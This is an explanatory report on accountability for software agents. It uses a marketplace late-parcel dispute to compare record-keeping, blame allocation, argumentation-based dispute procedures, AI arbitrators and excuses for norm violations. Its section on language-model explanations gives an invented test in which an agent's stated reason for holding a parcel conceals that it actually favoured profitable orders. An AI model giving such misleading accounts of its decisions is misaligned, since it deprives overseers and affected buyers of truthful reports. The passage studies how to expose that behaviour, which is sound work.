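If the label never arrives, the marketplace has violated its commitment and S's commitment expires. S can defend itself by pointing to the messages, without arguing about what the parties had assumed. But if S accepts an impossible goal without asking for what it would need, the protocol makes S accountable for the failure, because its acceptance implied that the goal was possible.

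Cranefield and Oren think norms and commitments are necessary but not sufficient. They regard the Turin group's work as a well-founded way to handle the information phase when designers have built similar agents with a common view of the task. In an open system, agents belong to different organisations and may have different knowledge, plans and norms. A single report may then raise further questions, so the agents must be able to debate. They need to answer "why" questions, and "what if" questions about what would have happened with different information or a different norm.

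Chopra and Singh disagree with Cranefield and Oren mainly about how to define accountability. Commenting on an earlier paper by Cranefield, Oren and a colleague, they agree that it is useful for agents to explain themselves and argue, but they see these abilities as helping agents meet accountability requirements, not as part of what accountability means. Their definition seems right, since B's right to ask doesn't depend on how well S can answer. But that right is of little use to B if S can only repeat its log. Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda rather than a working system, so nobody yet knows how well their agents would debate.

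A small building job shows how the three approaches differ in practice. In an example from Baldoni and colleagues, Carol hires Bob to fill the cracks in her old walls and Alice to paint them white afterwards. Nobody tells Bob what colour of filler to use, and he uses dark filler from a tin that he has already opened. Alice now needs twice as much paint, so she can't do a good job at the agreed price. Baldoni and colleagues leave open who is accountable, but the approaches would probably lead to different inquiries:

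| Approach | Likely inquiry |
|---|---|
| Norms between principals (Chopra and Singh) | Carol can ask Alice and Bob about the work each promised her. Alice can demand an account from Bob only if some norm binds him to her. |
| Agreed goals (Baldoni and colleagues) | Alice accepted the goal without making light-coloured walls a condition, so she answers for it. |
| Debate (Cranefield and Oren) | Carol questions both, may find neither at fault, and specifies the colour of the filler next time. |

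Alice might fairly object to the second result, because most bricklayers use white filler and nobody can list every ordinary condition in advance. A protocol that counts only stated conditions also encourages agents to state many of them. A marketplace could limit this by publishing standard conditions, such as a working dispatch interface, that apply unless the parties agree otherwise.

### What record the agent must keep

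An agent can't give a good account of a decision if it kept no record of it. Cranefield and Oren call the record of a particular task its trace. It should contain the relevant facts at each point where the agent made a decision, the options it considered, the option it chose and why, and the results it observed. Suppose B's parcel left at hour 52 because a carrier failed to turn up. S's trace might contain:

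| Part of the trace | Entry for B's order |
|---|---|
| Facts | B paid at hour 0. At hour 40 the carrier cancelled its collection. |
| Options | Book another carrier for $30, or wait for the next free collection at hour 52. |
| Reason for the choice | S's instructions limit shipping costs to $15 per order. |
| Result | The carrier collected the parcel at hour 52. |

With only the facts and the result, S would seem to have been unlucky. The options and the reason show that S could have met the deadline and that its principal's spending limit stopped it. B would want to see these entries, and S's principal might prefer not to keep them.

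Whoever decides what is relevant therefore strongly influences which charges and defences are possible later. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations*, give a formal test of relevance. They describe a task as a workflow, a set of events with constraints on their order, and count an event as relevant if it changes what remains to be done. In their example, a yoghurt factory takes a cup and switches on the filler, in either order, then fills the cup, then puts on the lid. The account "cup taken, filler on, lid on" shows that something went wrong, because the lid went on before the cup was filled.

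This test is precise and easy to automate, but it covers only events in the workflow. S's spending limit is not an event, so the test would leave out the fact that best explains the delay. Chopra and Singh argue for a different minimum, which is that both parties should be able to observe whatever a requirement mentions. The late-dispatch norm mentions payment, dispatch and outages, so B should be able to see the marketplace's outage log as well as S's record.

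Cranefield and Oren doubt that there is a provably correct choice of what a trace must contain. The two parties may disagree about what is relevant, and their views may change with circumstances. It may also be unclear how detailed the record should be, or how often the agent should check events outside its control. They suggest that an organisation's norms could settle these questions. This is sensible if the organisation sets the norms before a dispute, because otherwise the accused chooses the evidence.

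A complete trace is also usually more than a human account-taker can analyse, so the agent may have to offer a summary that the two of them refine through questions. S could leave awkward facts out of its summary, so the marketplace should be able to compare the summary with the full trace.

Detailed records reduce privacy, particularly when an agent works for several people at once. Chopra and Singh mention a doctor who misses a routine appointment because of an emergency. The patient may trust him more once she learns the reason, but he can't explain it without telling her something about another patient. Similarly, S might justify delaying B's order by showing that it had rushed medical supplies to somebody else. S could show those details to the marketplace and have it confirm to B only that the reason was genuine. B would then have to trust the marketplace's assessment of evidence that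 B can't see.

Restricting who can examine what also helps. Baldoni and colleagues want the body that judges an agent to observe everything relevant within its own organisation and nothing beyond it. This protects S's dealings on other marketplaces, but it also prevents the marketplace judging S from seeing an outside cause, such as a competing sale that used up S's stock, unless S discloses it.

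### When several agents contributed

A warehouse agent, a seller agent and a carrier agent may all handle B's parcel. If it is late, B wants to know whom to ask, and the marketplace wants to know who was at fault. These may be different agents. S made the commitment to B, so S has to answer to B even if the warehouse caused the delay. S can then demand an account from the warehouse. In the agreements Baldoni and colleagues describe, an agent can have a duty to account for a process it doesn't carry out, as long as it can get the necessary information from the agents that do.

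An agent should not have to answer for an outcome it could not control, even if it caused that outcome. For instance, a bank teller who hands over money during a robbery directly causes the loss, but nobody would hold her accountable for it.

In 2018, Baldoni and colleagues proposed a rule for deciding who is at fault when one agent's work depends on another's. The first agent in the sequence that doesn't complete its goal answers for that goal and for every later goal that depended on it. If the warehouse never packs the parcel, it also answers for the missed dispatch and the missed delivery. Agents can predict how this rule will apply, but it doesn't cover harm caused by an agent that completes its own goal. Bob filled the walls as agreed, so under this rule Alice is at fault and he is not.

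Another method divides responsibility into shares. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, borrows the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. For N agents, agent i's share of responsibility for an event e is:

ρᵢ(e) = Σ over groups G without i of [ |G|! × (N − |G| − 1)! / N! ] × [ φ(e, G ∪ {i}) − φ(e, G) ]

Here φ(e, G) is 1 if the event would still have happened when only the agents in G could influence what led up to it, and 0 otherwise. The formula is a weighted average, over every group that agent i could join, of whether adding i makes the event happen when it otherwise would not have.

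Suppose that Carol's walls would have been fine if Bob had used white filler, or if either Alice or Carol had told him which colour to use. The problem arises only when all three act as they did. Bob makes a difference only to the group that already contains Alice and Carol. That group has a weight of 2! × 0! / 3!, so Bob's share is one third. By the same reasoning, Alice and Carol get a third each. If Bob would have ignored Alice, only he and Carol could have prevented the problem, so each gets a half and Alice gets nothing.

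The shares therefore depend on what would have happened otherwise, which the parties can dispute. They also don't show who had a duty to act. Carol's one-third share doesn't mean she wronged anyone, since there may have been no norm requiring her to choose the filler. *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* notes that people often use the word "cause" for both causation and accountability, and that norms may affect which cause they pick out. Many people would probably call Bob the cause, because he did something unusual for a bricklayer.

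Software can't rerun history to find out what would have happened, so Alqithami's system uses an approximation: it tests statistically whether an agent's past activity helps to predict later events. This can mislead, since an agent that always announces a dispatch just before it happens would predict the dispatch without causing it. In simulations where a tenth of the agents behaved adversarially, the agent that the system ranked as most responsible was the right one 97% of the time on average. That is a good result, but the experimenter knew which agents were the culprits. A real dispute between agents that all behaved reasonably may have no right answer to check the ranking against.

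### Tracing an act to a principal

A penalty usually falls on an agent's principal, so B needs to connect S's conduct to a person or company. In the design Singh and colleagues describe for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, the project for sharing scientific instruments, every user, resource and organisation has a unique identity and an agent that represents it in the software. The project acts as the root organisation for these identities. A schoolteacher who wants data from a researcher's sensors has to authenticate and join the right community, which means accepting its rules. If he misuses the data, his identity links the misuse to him, and his membership shows which rules he accepted.

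The log must also be hard to alter. Alqithami's system records each event with an identifier, a time, a type and its content, and links it to the events that seem to have influenced it. Agents sign their messages with cryptographic keys so that others can't forge them. The system also stores short codes computed from the entries, so if somebody later changes an entry, the codes will no longer match the log. Sharing these codes instead of the entries can protect privacy, because the marketplace needs to see an original entry only if a dispute arises, and can then check that it matches.

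A secure log can still contain false entries. If a carrier's scanner has a fast clock, the log will preserve the wrong time. A signature proves only that somebody used a certain key. If a company runs fifty seller agents with one key, the signature identifies the company, which is enough for B's $20 claim but not to find the faulty agent. If one agent passes a task to another, the log must record the handoff, or the trail will end at the first agent.

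Chopra and Singh argue that traceability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability". It is not sufficient because proof that S sent a message doesn't entitle a stranger to an explanation. It is not necessary because B can demand an account from S when no parcel has left by hour 48, without tracing any act, since S made the commitment. Tracing matters much more when no commitment identifies who must give an account, for example when an unknown agent floods S with fake orders.

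### Can a language model's stated reasons serve as an account?

Cranefield and Oren draw on the work of Patricia Day and Rudolf Klein to trace two old meanings of the word "account". The steward of an estate kept accounts that an auditor could check against clear standards. An elected official in ancient Athens had to justify his conduct before a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence, so his account had to persuade. A language model's explanation of its own decision is closer to this second kind of account.

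The operator could audit the supply robot's answer in the earthquake because it cited a stored norm and the age of its map, and she could look up both. A language model could give the same answer, but it produces explanations the way it produces any other text, so its explanation may be plausible without describing what led to the decision. Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it writes afterwards, because it can influence the act, but the model may still rely on something it doesn't write down. If the models in He and colleagues' test did judge the family's refrigerator rule by ordinary kitchens, they could still have cited that rule as their only reason.

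The marketplace can test a stated reason by changing the fact it mentions and running the agent again, which is a practical version of Cranefield and Oren's "what if" questions. Suppose S runs on a language model and explains that it held B's parcel because the address looked incomplete. The address really was incomplete, so the explanation is true as far as it goes. The marketplace then runs the agent 20 times on each of three versions of the order, with these invented results:

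| Version of the order | Runs in which the agent held the parcel |
|---|---|
| Original order | 17 of 20 |
| Same order with a complete address | 16 of 20 |
| Original address, but a higher profit for S | 4 of 20 |

Completing the address hardly changes the outcome, but raising the profit does. So the agent was probably giving priority to more profitable orders, which its explanation didn't mention. B could use this result to challenge S's excuse.

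Such a test shows how the agent tends to behave, but not what happened on the disputed occasion. It also requires the same model, instructions and input. A model's behaviour can change within weeks while its name stays the same, as it did in Simpson and colleagues' tests, so a test run weeks later may in effect examine a different agent.

Independent records can make up for some of this. The platform that runs the agent, not the model itself, should record what the model received, which tools it used, what it sent and which version was running. These records can contradict an explanation. For example, if S claims to have held a parcel because of a recall notice, the log may show that the agent never opened the notice. But a log of inputs and actions can't show how much weight the model gave each input, so an explanation consistent with the log may still be wrong.

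How much this matters depends on the norm. S violates the late-dispatch norm by being late, whatever its reasons, so the marketplace can decide that charge from the dispatch times alone. If S argues that the parcel was dangerous, the marketplace can check whether it was and whether S had that information at the time. Stated reasons matter most when the norm itself is about reasons, such as a ban on delaying orders because of the buyer's nationality. An agent that broke this ban could easily give a different reason, so B would do better to compare how S treated similar orders from buyers of other nationalities.

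## How is a disputed charge argued and decided?

Buyer B may still want the $20 after hearing seller S's account of the late parcel. B and S then need a procedure that determines what each side may argue and when the argument is over. Dignum and colleagues outline one for decisions by black-box systems, between the person the decision affects and a representative who has to answer for the system. If the marketplace's software accepts B's charge, S is the affected party and the marketplace has to defend the charge.

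### Grounds of challenge

Dignum and colleagues list seven kinds of argument that somebody might bring against a decision. Their examples come mostly from a bank, but each kind could also come up over the late parcel, which left 52 hours after payment:

| Ground | Possible argument |
|---|---|
| Values | S: It is unfair to fine a seller for the platform's own failure. |
| Norms | S: The marketplace recently excused other small sellers who were a few hours late. |
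| Factual error | S: The payment arrived two hours later than the log shows. |
| Wrong application of a norm | S: The software counted the 48 hours from the order, not from the payment. |
| Misplaced counts-as | B: Trouble with the search page does not count as an outage. |
| Similar case | S: Another seller had the same outage and the same delay, and paid nothing. |
| Counterexample | B: S claims it could dispatch only through the interface, but other sellers booked a carrier by phone. |

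The grounds overlap. In the bank example for "norms", an applicant points out that other people in her income bracket recently got loans, which could just as well be an argument from similar cases. But the choice of ground affects what a party has to prove and what it can win. S can support a claim of factual error with a payment receipt, and the marketplace can then correct the charge. A receipt doesn't help S argue that the norm is unfair, and whoever hears that argument may have no power to change the norm.

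The list is only illustrative, but an institution that wants software to arbitrate needs a strict list of permitted arguments and evidence. Choosing what goes on it gives the institution a lot of influence over the results. A marketplace might leave out arguments about fairness because software handles them badly, and S could not then raise what may be its best objection. Dignum and colleagues suggest that the list could be open to challenge and audit.

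An appeal must specify whether it disputes the system's input data, how the system turned that data into a decision, or the decision itself. Appeals lead to local changes, such as cancelling one charge, while audits by authorised third parties lead to global changes to the algorithm.

### A dialogue in turns

The two sides take turns to put forward arguments, each made up of a premise and a conclusion in a language they have agreed on. There are three types of argument. A supposition is a claim without evidence, an association supports a conclusion with other claims, and a perception rests on the input that the system used. The examples in the paper fit together into a short dispute about a youth loan:

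1. The bank supposes that the loan should be rejected.
2. The applicant supposes that it should not. This amounts to asking why.
3. The bank offers an association: she cannot apply for a youth loan because she is over 18.
4. She offers a conflicting association: she can apply because she is under 25 and unemployed. Her argument wins if it is stronger, for instance because the loan conditions contain an explicit exception for such people.
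5. The bank offers a perception: her ID card shows that she is 26.

Suppositions save time, because neither side has to prove what nobody doubts. When a party offers an association, its premises enter the dialogue as suppositions, so the other side can question any of them by supposing the opposite. Suppositions are generally the weakest arguments and perceptions the strongest. A perception can still fail if the input was wrong, such as when the bank's scanner misreads the date on her card.

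After each turn, the arguments so far either support the bank's decision or they don't. The dialogue ends when a party has no argument strong enough to change this. The appeal succeeds if the bank cannot restore support for its decision, and fails if the applicant cannot remove that support. The applicant loses at step 5 unless she can answer the argument about the ID card.

The possible dialogues about a decision form a tree, with the decision at the root and one dialogue along each branch. Dignum and colleagues propose attaching obligations and permissions to the end of each branch. If S's appeal succeeds, the marketplace might have to cancel the charge and correct S's record. If it fails, S might have to pay B within a week. They leave open how arguments would generate these obligations. Without them, S could win the argument and not get its $20 back, so an institution that adopted the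 dialogue would have to write the obligations itself.

Loizos Michael, a member of the team, worked out the technical details in a 2024 workshop paper, *Explanatory Compliance*. Dignum and colleagues draw from it the view that a justification is an explanation that complies with the specification of how the system should decide, which may consist of norms, laws and standards. The bank therefore does not need separate statements to explain and justify its decision. It gives its reasons, and the dialogue tests whether the specification allows them.

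### Computing which arguments stand

After several turns, someone has to work out which side is winning. The usual tool is the argumentation framework, introduced by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung in 1995, which represents a dispute as a set of arguments and the attacks between them. Dung's method does not depend on what the arguments are about.

There are several ways to decide which arguments to accept. The most cautious of the standard ones produces the *grounded extension*:

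1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers have all been rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The late-dispatch dispute has four arguments so far:

- **a:** S dispatched after 52 hours, so it broke the 48-hour limit.
- **b:** A 6-hour outage does not count toward the limit, so S took only 46 hours. This attacks a.
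- **c:** The dispatch interface was down for only 3 hours, so S took 49 hours. This attacks b.
- **d:** Logs show that calls to the dispatch interface failed throughout the 6 hours. This attacks c.

The result changes with every new argument:

| Arguments so far | Grounded extension | The charge |
|---|---|---|
| a | {a} | Stands |
| a, b | {b} | Falls |
| a, b, c | {a, c} | Stands |
| a, b, c, d | {b, d} | Falls |

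When the only arguments are a, b and c, nothing attacks c, so c stands. It defeats b, the only objection to a, so the charge stands. Once S adds d, nothing attacks d, so d stands and defeats c. With c defeated, b stands and defeats the charge.

In mathematical notation, let F(E) be the set of arguments that E defends, meaning that for each attacker of such an argument, some member of E attacks that attacker. The grounded extension is the result of starting with the empty set and applying F until nothing changes. For all four arguments:

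F(∅) = {d}
F({d}) = {b, d}
F({b, d}) = {b, d}

S wins here even under B's definition of an outage because, according to the logs, the dispatch interface itself was down for all 6 hours. The marketplace can therefore decide the case without settling what counts as an outage, though the next seller may have the same dispute.

The result is also provisional. Suppose B replies that the calls failed because S's access key had expired. This argument defeats d, which restores c and a, so S owes $20 again. The marketplace therefore needs a deadline for new arguments, and perhaps a rule for reopening a case when important evidence turns up later.

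The calculation assumes that c attacks b and b does not attack c. If the marketplace considers b and c equally good, they attack each other. Every argument among a, b and c then has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. A bolder method uses *preferred extensions*, which are sets of arguments that don't attack each other, that defend all their members, and that can't be enlarged without breaking one of these conditions. Here these are {b} and {a, c}, so each side has a defensible position. Van Berkel and Straßer prove that grounded and preferred extensions correspond to cautious and bold ways of deriving obligations from conflicting norms. The same method can therefore be used for disputes about which norm applies and about whether an agent broke it.

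A dialogue and a framework might give different answers if the turn-taking rules prevented a party from using a good argument. Fan and Toni, in *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, define which moves are legal and how to determine the outcome, and prove a formal connection between dialogues and three standard ways of evaluating arguments. Such a proof can reassure S that the procedure won't distort the arguments the parties make, but it can't help if S never thinks to ask for the logs.

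### Earlier dispute protocols

In the 2000s, researchers on norm-governed systems were already treating disputes as something that needs norms. Alexander Artikis, Marek Sergot and Jeremy Pitt specified a protocol in which a proponent and an opponent argue before a third agent, the determiner. Their specification separates physical ability, power and permission, as in the committee example. An agent can object to another's move, and an optional rule treats silence as consent. Pitt and other colleagues later applied a norm-governed approach to alternative dispute resolution, which means settling disputes outside a court.

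This separation is useful when an arbiter makes a mistake. Suppose the marketplace's arbiter has the power to declare a winner and an obligation to declare the party whose arguments stand. If it declares B the winner when S's arguments stand, the declaration takes effect, but the arbiter has violated a norm that S can cite on appeal.

These protocols cover only part of what the late-dispatch dispute needs. According to a 2017 editorial in the *Journal of Applied Logics*, nobody had yet proposed a comprehensive formal model of normative reasoning from arguments. In 2025, Dignum and colleagues still found no dialogue framework that could handle the interactive process of contesting a decision.

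### What a contestable system must be able to do

A dialogue accomplishes little if the system on the other side cannot answer or change. According to Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, contestable AI has four requirements:

- The contested system can explain its decisions.
- The challenger can provide grounds for a challenge.
- Both can interact.
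- The contested system can redress any problem that the challenger successfully raises.

The challenger may be a person or another automated system, so the requirements also cover a case where B's agent challenges S's. Most earlier research considered only human challengers.

The paper's example is a bank that lends only to people in continuous employment, which it defines as having a job and no career breaks. Suppose an applicant, Anna, has a job but once took a break, so the bank refuses her. She could object to the result, which she can do without strictly needing an explanation. She could object to the reasoning in her case, for instance because her break was parental leave. Or she or a regulator could object to the whole model because its definition of continuous employment excludes everyone who has taken a break.

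Each challenge needs a different explanation. To challenge the reasoning in her case, Anna needs to see the steps that led from her break to the refusal. A list of influential features would mention the break but not the rule that made it decisive. The broader challenge needs an explanation of how the model treats everybody. *Two Means to an End Goal* points out that policy texts often don't specify which of these explanations an institution owes, or whether it must give them before or after a decision. A bank could therefore satisfy such a text with an explanation that doesn't help Anna make her challenge.

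Leofante and colleagues also want explanations to be faithful and robust. A faithful explanation reflects the model's real reasoning. Without one, Anna may win an argument about a rule the model never used. If explanations are robust, two people with similar applications don't get completely different ones.

Redress is easy in this example, because the bank can add an exception for parental leave to its rule. A neural network may have no rule to edit. Leofante and colleagues cite a method that lets users see groups of words associated with individual features inside a text classifier. Users can disable a feature they object to, and the developers then retrain the model to work without it. This could remove a prejudice that affects many people, but it is a slow way to resolve a $20 dispute. For S, the redress would be a refund, and the developers could repair the model later.

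Leofante and colleagues make the larger claim that computational argumentation, the field that builds on frameworks like Dung's, is "ideally and uniquely suited" to meet all these requirements. They support this claim with separate pieces of research on explanation, interaction and redress. But they acknowledge that future work will have to provide evidence by building contestable systems this way, and that other formal techniques could also help. The cited research makes it plausible that computational argumentation is suited to the task. That it is uniquely suited is much harder to accept, since an institution could meet the four requirements without it, for example through a good complaints department.

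### An automated arbitrator

Christodoulos Ioannou and Loizos Michael built a prototype that decides who is winning a contesting dialogue. They presented it in October 2024 at a workshop track, Juris-Informatics Center's *AI Compliance Mechanisms for Legal/Ethical Norms*. The prototype represents arguments as rules in a programming language called Prudens and gives each rule a priority, lowest for suppositions and highest for perceptions. After every turn, it checks whether the arguments so far support the original decision. It also has a simple interface for ordinary language.

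Their example is an invented dialogue between a bank officer and a loan applicant. With the priorities they give, the lead changes every turn:

| Turn | Argument | Ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bank: Your application is rejected. | Bank |
| 2 | Applicant: Why? | Applicant |
| 3 | Bank: You have high care-giving obligations and a low credit score. | Bank |
| 4 | Applicant: I'm a good existing customer, with an old account and frequent transactions. | Applicant |
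| 5 | Bank: You don't qualify as one, because your balance has been low for over a year. | Bank |
| 6 | Applicant: Why is my credit score low? | Applicant |
| 7 | Bank: It is 582. | Bank |
| 8 | Applicant: It is 590. | Applicant |
| 9 | Bank: Anything below 600 is low. | Bank |
| 10 | Applicant: Why are my care-giving obligations high? | Applicant |
| 11 | Bank: You are female and have two children. | Bank |
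| 12 | Applicant: Gender should not be used to determine care-giving obligations. | Applicant |

The applicant wins because of her objection to the use of her gender. Her correction at turn 8 was right, since the bank's information was out of date, but it made no difference because 590 is also below 600.

The software treats the objection in turn 12 as a perception, the strongest type, which is supposed to report a fact. But the objection is a claim about what the bank may do. It may well be right in law, but the program didn't derive it. Ioannou and Michael gave it top priority when they wrote the rules, so in effect they decided the legal question before the dialogue began.

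The demonstration assumes that the arbitrator knows every possible argument in the case and its correct priority. It also leaves aside how the arbitrator would check whether a claimed fact is true. It therefore shows that software can keep track of a twelve-turn dispute when people have prepared the rules for it. Handling an unexpected argument that an angry applicant makes in their own words would be a much harder test.

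### Language models as arguers and arbitrators

Language models could reduce this preparation, because they can read arguments that nobody has translated into rules. In 2024, Gabriel Freedman and several of Leofante's other co-authors developed a system in which a language model generates arguments for and against a claim, and a formal method computes a verdict from them. A person who disagrees can challenge a particular argument rather than the verdict as a whole.

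Models can also help the parties reach an agreement without a ruling. In *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) evaluate language models as intermediaries that choose a type of intervention and write messages to people in a dispute. A good intermediary calms tempers and clears up misunderstandings. If S offered B $10, they might both be happier than after a long argument about outages. But a model's skill at this is little evidence that it can correctly decide which of them is right.

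Commercial arbitration already uses AI to draft awards. The American Arbitration Association and its international division planned to launch an AI arbitrator for construction disputes in November 2025, according to *AI arbitrators*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith. The system considers only documents, with no hearings or live testimony. The association trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. The service is now available for cases with two parties, and a human arbitrator reviews each draft before it becomes binding.

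A dispute like S and B's would suit this format because nearly all the evidence is logs. But training a model on earlier awards may teach it how arbitrators usually decide, which doesn't help a party whose argument is new or who thinks the usual decision is wrong.

The makers of another AI arbitration service tested it on 100 hypothetical disputes and graded the results themselves. They reported no hallucinations, no incomplete answers and only two ungrounded sources, and concluded that it performs as well as human arbitrators. That conclusion goes beyond the three measures, because an opinion can be complete and cite real sources but still favour the wrong party. They advertised a flat price of $10,000 per dispute, compared with $100,000 for human arbitration, but that is still too expensive for a $20 claim.

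Tests of how models apply rules provide more relevant evidence. S's defence relies on an exception to the 48-hour limit, and the leading model in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues made its mistakes on exceptions. Because that model's error rate changed within weeks, an institution should test the version it uses, on disputes like its own.

### Who decides which argument is stronger?

In the late-dispatch dispute, S wins because its logs defeat B's claim about the 3-hour failure. If a marketplace rule ranked the marketplace's own status page above a seller's logs, and the page showed a 3-hour failure, d would no longer defeat c. The changed ranking would make S owe $20, even though the events and arguments are the same.

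The three proposals differ on where the ranking comes from. Ioannou and Michael assume that a correct ranking exists and that the arbitrator knows it. Bassiliades, Spanoudakis and Kakas (2018), in *Towards Multipolicy Argumentation*, consider a community where each stakeholder has a private policy for decisions that affect the others, and an arbitrator's higher-level policy sets the priorities among them. Dignum and colleagues let external factors, such as an explicit exception, determine which argument is stronger, but they also let the parties argue about it.

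The last answer seems the fairest. S could argue that the status page is unreliable because staff update it by hand, and the marketplace would have to defend its ranking. But the parties could then dispute the strength of those arguments too, so somebody eventually has to end the dispute. For a small claim, it is probably enough to publish the ranking in advance and allow one challenge to it. The marketplace should not write the ranking alone, because it has an interest in showing that the failure was short.

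### Who bears the burden of proof?

When b and c attack each other, the grounded extension is empty, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the accuser has to establish the violation, the charge fails because a is not in the extension, but if S has to establish its innocence, the charge is upheld because b is not in the extension either.

Both the dialogue model and the prototype initially put the burden of proof on the institution. A decision given without reasons is only a supposition, so the applicant can remove its support just by asking why. Robo-debt, an Australian system, instead put the burden on individuals by pressing them to prove they owed nothing.

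But somebody still has to ask for the evidence. If S says nothing, a is the only argument, nothing attacks it, and the charge stands even if it is false. The marketplace could prevent some of this by automatically asking "What is the evidence?" in every case, so that a charge fails unless the accuser supplies a record. This would eliminate charges with no evidence, but not those based on a scanner with a fast clock, because the record would look normal.

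The burden of proof can also differ from one issue to the next. S is relying on an exception, so it seems reasonable to ask S to prove the outage. But the marketplace has the best records of its own failures, so it would be fairer to require S only to identify the outage, and then have the marketplace produce the logs.

Frameworks like Dung's also don't specify how much proof is enough. An argument either attacks another or it doesn't, however weak the evidence behind it. The marketplace might accept one scan from the carrier as proof when $20 is at stake but require several independent records before it suspends a seller. It would have to apply these standards when it decides which attacks to include.

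### Can an ordinary person take part?

The formal dialogue requires both parties to agree on a language for their premises and conclusions. Few loan applicants could write an argument in Prudens, so software has to translate what they write, and it can make mistakes. Suppose a human seller writes, "Your site was down all afternoon." If the software records this as argument b, the claim that there was a 6-hour outage, B's argument c still defeats it. If the software records it as d, the claim that the dispatch interface was failing the whole time, the seller wins. The software should therefore show people its version of what they wrote and let them correct it.

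A more serious difficulty is that the applicant in the sample dialogue wins only because she keeps asking questions after losing the argument about her credit score. She has to speak six times, and if she had given up at turn 9, the bank's decision would have stood even though it depended on her gender. Many people would give up long before that, particularly if they had already been wrong about something.

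Leofante and colleagues mention earlier proposals to let third-party representatives argue on her behalf and to allow group challenges similar to class actions. A software agent could also represent her, though a bank can probably afford a better one.

Another solution is possible in the prototype, because its arbitrator has access to all the possible arguments. It could search for a winning reply that the applicant missed and tell her about it, or at least not uphold the decision while such a reply exists. The result would then depend less on persistence, but the arbitrator would be less neutral, and the bank could reasonably ask it to look for the bank's missed arguments too.

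### Who reviews the arbitrator?

A formal arbitrator's calculation is easy to check because anyone who reruns it with the same arguments and priorities gets the same result. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on the inputs, checking whether the software left out an argument, misunderstood one or ranked it wrongly. S could then appeal on the ground that d should have defeated c.

A language model's verdict is harder to check, because its stated reasons are weak evidence of how it decided. If the model lists the arguments and attacks it relied on, somebody can recompute the result from the list.

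Courts and arbitration bodies that use automation generally keep a person available to review its output. In the online service for small money claims in England and Wales, an algorithm sets the instalments when a defendant admits a debt but asks for time to pay, and either side can ask a judge to reconsider. The American Arbitration Association has a human arbitrator review every draft. Review on request costs less but helps only those who ask. Reviewing every draft covers everyone, although a reviewer with many drafts and little time may simply approve them.

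Individual reviews can also miss a bias that shows up only across many cases. *Interrogating the Black Box* (2021) proposes a dialogue in which an investigator agent questions a suspect agent to find out if it follows a given policy. A separate acceptance protocol determines whether the answers comply. Because a learning system may answer the same question differently each time, the protocol uses argumentation instead of statistics to judge whether a property holds consistently.

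An arbitrator could be the suspect in such a dialogue. The investigator might submit the late-dispatch dispute several times, changing only the seller's size or whether the marketplace would lose money if the seller won. If the verdict changed, S and sellers who had already paid would have good reason to ask for a different arbitrator.

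## Should a violation be punished, excused or taken as a reason to change the norm?

After ruling that seller S broke the late-dispatch norm, the marketplace still has to decide how to respond. It could charge S the full $20, reduce or waive the fee, or conclude that the norm itself is flawed. It may also owe buyer B something even if S deserves no punishment.

### Justifications, excuses and explanations

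If S holds back a parcel because the battery inside is leaking, it has a justification, but if a flood in its warehouse stops it from shipping the parcel, it has only an excuse. The marketplace may want other sellers to copy a justified act. After an excused one, it should look for a way to prevent the cause.

*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the moral philosopher Bernard Gert's test for justifications to software agents. A violation is strongly justifiable if all impartial and reasonable agents would publicly allow it, weakly justifiable if only some would, and unjustifiable if none would. Speeding is strongly justifiable for a driverless taxi whose passenger has a medical emergency, but unjustifiable for one that speeds on an empty road to save time. Because agents must be willing to allow the violation publicly, S can't claim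 an exception that it wouldn't want other sellers to know about and use.

For excuses, Boella, van der Torre and Villata (2009), in *Representing Excuses in Social Dependence Networks*, distinguish five classes. In the marketplace they might look like this:

| Class | What it appeals to | What S might argue |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | What the agent knew | The notice of B's payment never arrived. |
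| Power-based | What the agent was able to do | A flood closed the warehouse. |
| Norm-based | Another norm with priority | The safety hold required S to wait. |
| Counts-as | How the agent interpreted a fact | S thought that leaving a parcel in a locker counted as dispatch. |
| Social | What others commonly do | Other sellers are often a few hours late. |

Two of these classes overlap with denying the violation. If the safety hold took priority, S had no duty to dispatch by hour 48, so it has nothing to excuse. S needs the excuse only if the marketplace decides that the deadline took priority but that S's mistake was understandable. The same applies to the locker. S should therefore argue first that it complied, then offer the same facts as an excuse in case that argument fails.

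Boella and colleagues judge excuses by whether they preserve other agents' trust, and suggest that norm-based excuses do so better than counts-as excuses. This is plausible, since a seller that followed the wrong norm was at least trying to follow one, while an argument about the meaning of "dispatch" can look like a quibble. "Everyone does it" is probably S's weakest excuse, but it could be very useful to the marketplace if it reveals that hardly anyone can meet the deadline.

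Researchers don't use these words consistently. In *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024), an agent accused of causing a bad outcome can excuse itself by giving a rational justification for choosing its strategy over the alternative. S could then excuse a delay by showing that a faster carrier would have cost $30. That makes S's choice understandable, but it is no reason for B to put up with a delay so that S can save money. Slavkovik and colleagues use "explanation" specifically for the reasons a protester gives for openly breaking a norm she wants to change.

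### Breaking a norm to serve its purpose

Violating a norm is sometimes better than complying with it. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *When and How to Violate Norms*, argue that neither making forbidden acts impossible nor giving agents fixed rules they must follow is adequate. Designers can't foresee every situation, so agents need to be able to break a norm when that is appropriate. They should decide when to do so by reasoning about the social and moral values the norm is supposed to serve.

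One way to do this is to extend the argumentation frameworks that compute which side of a dispute is ahead. In a value-based framework, each argument promotes a value, and an attack fails if the argument under attack promotes a higher-ranked value. With the leaking battery, S has two arguments that attack each other:

- **p:** Dispatch now, because B is expecting the parcel (reliability).
- **q:** Hold the parcel, because the battery could catch fire (safety).

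Without a ranking, neither argument defeats the other. If safety ranks above reliability, p's attack on q fails, q defeats p, and S should hold the parcel. If reliability ranks higher, S should dispatch it. Anyone who contests S's decision therefore needs to know how S ranked the values and who chose the ranking.

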